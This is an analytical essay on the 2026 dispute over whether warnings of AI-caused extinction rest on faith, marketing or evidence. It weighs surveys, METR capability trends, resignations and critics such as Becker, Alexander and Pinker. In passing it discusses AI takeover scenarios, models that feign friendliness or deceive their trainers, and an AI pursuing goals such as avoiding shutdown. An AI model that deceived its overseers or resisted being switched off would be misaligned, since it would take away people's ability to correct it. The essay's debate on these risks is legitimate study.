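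The comparison with religion is closest on salvation and doom. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres lists the promises as immortality, an end to suffering, a heaven in outer space, and resurrection for those who have their bodies frozen. Torres, who left an evangelical upbringing for transhumanism, says transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Greg Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, describes how the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski filed papers to register a church for the worship of an AI godhead.

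Many people in the dispute do not fit this pattern. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. MacAskill recommends many modest measures that each help a little. A hope with religious origins can also come true. Antibiotics, for example, cure diseases that people once prayed to be cured of.

The evidence for a chosen group is mostly social. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who spent a summer in a training programme at Lighthaven, told Metz that the programme was a more important way into AI safety than academia, and that even scientists outside the movement want to work on "something mythic". Becker says the believers think they have the inside track on the future. But a chosen people usually expects to be saved, and the doom that rationalists fear would spare nobody. Rationalists also disagree bitterly about who is at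 fault, and Brennan has often been to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

Andreessen used the word "cult" in earnest after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026. The man charged with the attack had cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness, and safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, overwhelmingly condemned the attack. The crime does not show whether warnings about AI rest on faith or evidence, because a warning that everyone may die can move someone to violence in either case.

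Barnett and colleagues make the fullest case that no test could refute the belief. They have an interest in making it, because they founded a start-up that safety advocates attack. They call the method of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, "more theology than science". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model's good behaviour reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could equally suspect a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office of poisoning them, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

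This is a strong objection to near-certainty. Yudkowsky has put the odds of doom from superintelligence at 99.5 per cent and Soares at above 95 per cent, and behaviour that fits a friendly machine as well as a hostile one cannot support such figures. But the objection does not make the whole field untestable. Barnett and colleagues count the good behaviour of today's models as evidence against the theory, which makes sense only if the theory predicts different behaviour. Researchers can also test parts of the argument, such as whether models deceive their trainers, although nobody can safely test its conclusion by building a superintelligence.

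*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the EA Forum, describes how one believer left. The writer thought for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat, until the physicist David Deutsch's ideas about knowledge and creativity changed their mind.

Sigal Samuel's Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025) uses "worldview", which is a better word than "religion". Samuel, who trained in philosophy, kept switching between the story in which superintelligence kills everyone and the story in which AI is a normal technology, as people do between the two animals in the rabbit-duck drawing. She concluded that each story is a worldview, meaning a set of assumptions, methods, predictions and values that support one another and can hide a faulty part. The term therefore applies to sceptics as well as believers. The Argument's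 *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* replies that when a book says everyone is going to die, the only question that matters is whether it is correct. Samuel's approach still helps answer that question, because it separates the predictions that can be checked against events from the rest.

### What has happened since

Events can partly test the claim that AGI is only a matter of faith. A week after his article appeared, Metz defended it to Zack Davis, a blogger who belongs to the rationalist community and has also criticised that community. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting*, Metz calls the argument for catastrophe "a leap of faith" because nobody knows how to build AGI. Davis objects that an uncertain argument is not a leap of faith. He cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, that the length of the tasks models could complete was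 doubling every seven months. Metz answers that trend lines sometimes stop. In his book, Becker says much the same about Moore's Law, the long run of regular doublings in the number of components on a computer chip.

This trend line got steeper. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about seven hours. The direction is clear, though the comparison is rough because METR used new and harder tasks for the latest figure.

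The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

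That counts against one of Becker's arguments. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* recounts that he asked ChatGPT whether the Great Wall of China was the only artificial structure visible from Spain. The chatbot answered no and listed other structures, including the Eiffel Tower and skyscrapers in Dubai. Becker expected such errors to continue until an AI truly understood how words relate to concepts. The errors may continue, but a system that makes things up can still do outstanding work in fields where a computer can catch and reject its mistakes.

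In April 2025 Becker told Hendrix that "there's no science to support the claims about AI". That is no longer reasonable to say about claims of rapid progress. Neither METR's result nor the Riemann proof amounts to AGI, since METR's tasks are largely software and a mathematician guided the proof. But both make it more likely that people can build machines that surpass humans at most intellectual work, and can do so fairly soon.

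They provide much less evidence about catastrophe. Häggström's case also needs the premise that such a machine may pursue goals at odds with human welfare, and a proof about prime numbers reveals nothing about the goals of the machine that wrote it. Greater ability makes a bad goal more dangerous but not more likely. Becker's political argument also still holds, because a machine that can prove theorems still cannot make governments agree to cut emissions.

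*Why We Must Abolish Silicon Valley and the Technofascists* (Ali, 2026) reports that in September 2026, during the week when warnings from former Anthropic employees spread online, Becker still thought the threat of a rogue AI was exaggerated. He may be right, but he can no longer base that view on such an AI being far off.

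## The articles after Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic, beginning the warnings that left Becker unconvinced. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced another of his posts, which had 24.1 million views within two days. In it he said that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that many senior figures sound calmer in the press than in private, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

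Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who stayed at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Two days after the resignation, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

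Critical articles followed within days. Unlike the investigations by Hao and Bordelon, they are opinion pieces, so their weight depends mostly on their arguments. Several appeared in left-wing magazines, but the left was divided. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) urged readers to be afraid and demand aggressive regulation.

### Do the warnings sell AI?

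Richard Seymour's Jacobin essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls the warnings "criti-hype", a word Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Serazio's Fortune commentary *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes the same case from the study of advertising. A customer may reason that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some emails. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, and a company valued that highly needs to be selling something extraordinary.

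Seymour thinks Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. Neither writer accuses Coxon of lying, so his denial of a marketing stunt doesn't answer them.

But it isn't clear that the warnings are good for business. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials he describes present AI as a friendly assistant that organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. Investors might respond differently from television viewers, but showing this would require evidence that they paid more because of the warnings.

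Cal Newport had complained about the AI companies' doom talk before Coxon resigned. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a glossy report that says its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that the company can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison is a fair criticism of the AI companies' excuses. It also shows why their warnings make an odd sales pitch, since no carmaker would expect such a report to sell trucks.

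The public was wary of AI too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated were promoting the attacks on people who warn about it. He concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too. If he is right about the backlash, at least part of the industry thinks the warnings are bad for it.

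The word "hype" also implies that the companies exaggerate what AI can do. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had expected much less progress than occurred. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. Todd comes from effective altruism and was partly assessing his own work. Because his comparison covers only abilities, it supports the leaders' claims about AI's power but does not test their claims about extinction.

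### Do they distract from present harms?

Seymour also says that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) says that such talk misdirects both opposition and regulation. In the libertarian magazine Reason, *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands.

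Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had already tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract readers from immediate harms, in a 2025 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They registered their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. In every condition, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

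The headline experiment is better evidence than Grunewald's and Friedrich's early attempts, and it counts heavily against the claim that readers have only a fixed amount of worry. But it can't show how legislators would have used their limited time, or newspapers their limited space, if Coxon had stayed in his job, so the claim about regulation is still open.

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that overstated claims about AI have encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and that people who don't know the technology are more likely to trust its mistakes. Exaggeration can cause harm in this way even if nobody stops caring about present harms. The objection applies more to boasts about AI's reliability than to warnings that it might escape control, since those warnings should make a hospital more careful.

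### Alexander's reply: worry outside the companies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger from the rationalist community, answered the critics on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He calls the charges of marketing, distraction and seeking favourable rules "clearly false". The first of his three arguments is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside.

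His main evidence is a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, conducted in 2024 and published in 2026. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something comparably bad, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

Katja Grace has led this survey four times, and its method is easiest to judge from the nearly identical 2023 round. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (15 per cent) took part. In one question, her team asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent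 and a mean of 16.2 per cent among 1,321 people for this wording. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

The response rate was 15 per cent, and frightened researchers may have been keener to reply. The same Harvard paper shows how large that effect can be. People who chose to attend a public event on AI risk gave a median answer of around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure, though the question and the date also differed. Grace's team tried to avoid this bias by paying participants and leaving risk out of the invitation. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. The best check is the median among respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, which was also 5 per cent.

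The breakdown by workplace and education matters more for the charge that AI safety is a Silicon Valley ideology. In 2023 the median estimate of the danger was at least 5 per cent among researchers in universities and in industry, and among those who took their first degrees in the United States, Europe and Asia. Researchers educated in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates, which is hard to explain by the social scene in Berkeley.

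A larger sample would not fix the survey's weaknesses. Grace belongs to the circle that the critics describe, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the questions raise extinction. Small changes in wording can also change the answers substantially. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated until 2116. Someone who expected the first by 2047 would have little reason to expect the second 69 years later. Knowing how to train a model also does not make someone good at predicting human extinction, and AI Impacts itself treats forecasts like these as rough estimates.

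Alexander's headline figure, "over half" in 2024, may also depend on wording. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The 2024 figure could reflect growing alarm or the use of the wording that produces the highest answers.

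On this evidence, researchers outside the companies also do not share Coxon's and Hubinger's sense of urgency. The question quoted above has no deadline, so a researcher who answers 5 per cent can give no more than 5 per cent for the next decade, which is less than half of Hubinger's minimum. The survey shows that many of these researchers take the danger seriously, but not that they are "just as concerned".

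Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

Alexander's other outsiders are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. This overlooks Hinton's years at Google, so Bengio is the better example of an outsider, but both men built their careers at Canadian universities, Hinton in Toronto and Bengio in Montreal. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If a financial interest is a reason to discount someone's view, it is a reason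 to discount LeCun's too.

Alexander also lists people who left the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions too. These sacrifices are strong evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of independence, because people who leave a company may stay in its intellectual circle. Kokotajlo, for example, later wrote a forecast with Alexander.

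### Warnings older than the companies

Alexander next argues that company leaders were giving these warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when Dario Amodei did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the danger from superintelligence, the record of which runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate.

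That year Amodei also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories working with an international body. Hedley later told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Hedley's account suggests that the safety plan and the business plan conflicted, at least at OpenAI.

Alexander's best argument against the marketing theory is that Amodei cannot have invented the danger in 2013 to advertise a product he would not have for years. The argument also gives some support to a different criticism, that the believers are few and alike, because it shows that the future head of Anthropic was talking with Yudkowsky at the start. And someone may adopt an idea for good reasons but later become reluctant to question it because a company now depends on it.

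The remaining argument, that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", has some merit. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. Such tools would restrain the signatories' own employers first, which makes them a strange way to enrich those employers, though rules on the most advanced work could still benefit a company that was already ahead. Companies also do foolish things, so the argument makes a plot less likely without ruling one out, and it does not count against a benefit that nobody planned.

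### Self-deception without a plot

Some critics, including the science writer Philip Ball, never alleged a plot. Ball's essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* appeared in Prospect a week before Alexander's reply. He says that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. It has been so successful that the men "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He thinks the public should challenge this framing rather than argue about the probabilities.

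Ball calls Coxon and Hubinger "mere foot soldiers" but accepts that nobody can say that of Hinton, who has a Nobel prize. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only gasp. Ball's answer is that years of industry myth-making had taught people to react that way. This may explain why viewers believed Hinton, but it doesn't explain why Hinton holds this view or give any reason to think he is mistaken.

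Ball's history also weakens his claim that the industry imposed the story. He notes himself that the warnings are old, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Neither man worked for an AI company. The industry took much of the story from academics, though it may have made it famous.

Maréchal, writing nine days after Coxon's post, also describes sincere believers, but she portrays them as far more dangerous. She argues that the "AI cult" has joined forces with the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic school of thought, and that its members are using their power to dismantle the institutions that keep other people safe. She admits that until 2025 she thought the ideas too absurd to debate. Her argument about power fits Musk much better than Coxon, because Coxon gave up what power he had.

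Alexander answers part of Ball's argument. If people with no stake in the industry share the fear, and Amodei had it before he had a stake, the stake can't have created it. The argument about foolish plots is irrelevant here, because people can deceive themselves without a plan.

The leaders of AI companies think that AI could kill everyone, and that their own company should therefore build it before somebody worse does. But Alexander mainly defends one of these beliefs. In Jacobin, Seymour says that "the risk is the justification". The second belief is much more convenient, because it lets people who fear AI keep their jobs, their shares and a clear conscience.

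Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar point against Alexander himself in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Alexander opposes the idea that worried employees should resign and raise the alarm. He wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safer. Buterin replies that this amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate the world with AI, because in both cases people decide that they are the good guys and so must get there first.

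One way to look for self-deception is to see which beliefs people drop when they no longer benefit from them. After leaving Anthropic, Coxon still feared AI but rejected the race to build it. This fits the view that self-interest supported the racing and not the fear. The evidence is weak, though, because people who already doubt the race are the most likely to leave.

### Objections to the forecasts themselves

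Some critics, including Seymour, argue that the predictions are wrong, regardless of who makes them or why. Seymour says a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that talk of its "goals" only describes regularities in its output. In his view, the theory of a rogue AI treats these descriptions as real causes that can produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

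Seymour is right that talk of goals can mislead, but a thermostat heats a house and a chess program takes an opponent's queen without wanting anything. Safety depends on whether a system keeps steering towards a result when people try to stop it. Seymour accepts that describing a model as having goals predicts its behaviour well in a range of tested circumstances. A takeover would happen in circumstances nobody has tested, which is a difficulty for both sides.

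The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus titled his objection "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030". Marcus had signed the 2023 call for a pause, so he is no defender of the industry. His title rejects a definite prediction with a date, but Coxon said that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is compatible with humanity probably surviving. Television viewers could easily have missed the difference.

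Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, has disputed the danger for longer. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that the scenarios require people who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but stupid enough to give it control without testing it. He said they also require a machine that can master the world but cannot understand what its makers wanted. He also argued that intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and does not imply a desire to dominate.

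In the autumn of 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in an open letter, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. Alexander agreed about debates, but in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he called Pinker's public writing about AI "dishonorable".

Pinker returned to the dispute in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). The article opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast by Alexander, Kokotajlo and others in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that the forecasters had named 2027 as the most likely year, which was then six weeks away. But the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030. The forecasters had named 2027 as the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and they said their median estimates were later. Pinker also reports Alexander's own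 estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, which is between one in five and one in three.

Pinker's older argument is more serious than the joke about the date, but both halves can be answered. People need not be stupid to release a machine they don't understand if each company fears that a rival will do so first. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* describe that pressure firsthand. And a machine could understand what its makers wanted without being disposed to do it, as a tax lawyer can understand what a law is for and still help a client avoid it. Pinker is right that intelligence alone does not produce a wish to dominate. Whether training produces something that works like one has to be settled by looking at how the systems behave, not by Pinker's credentials or Alexander's social circle.
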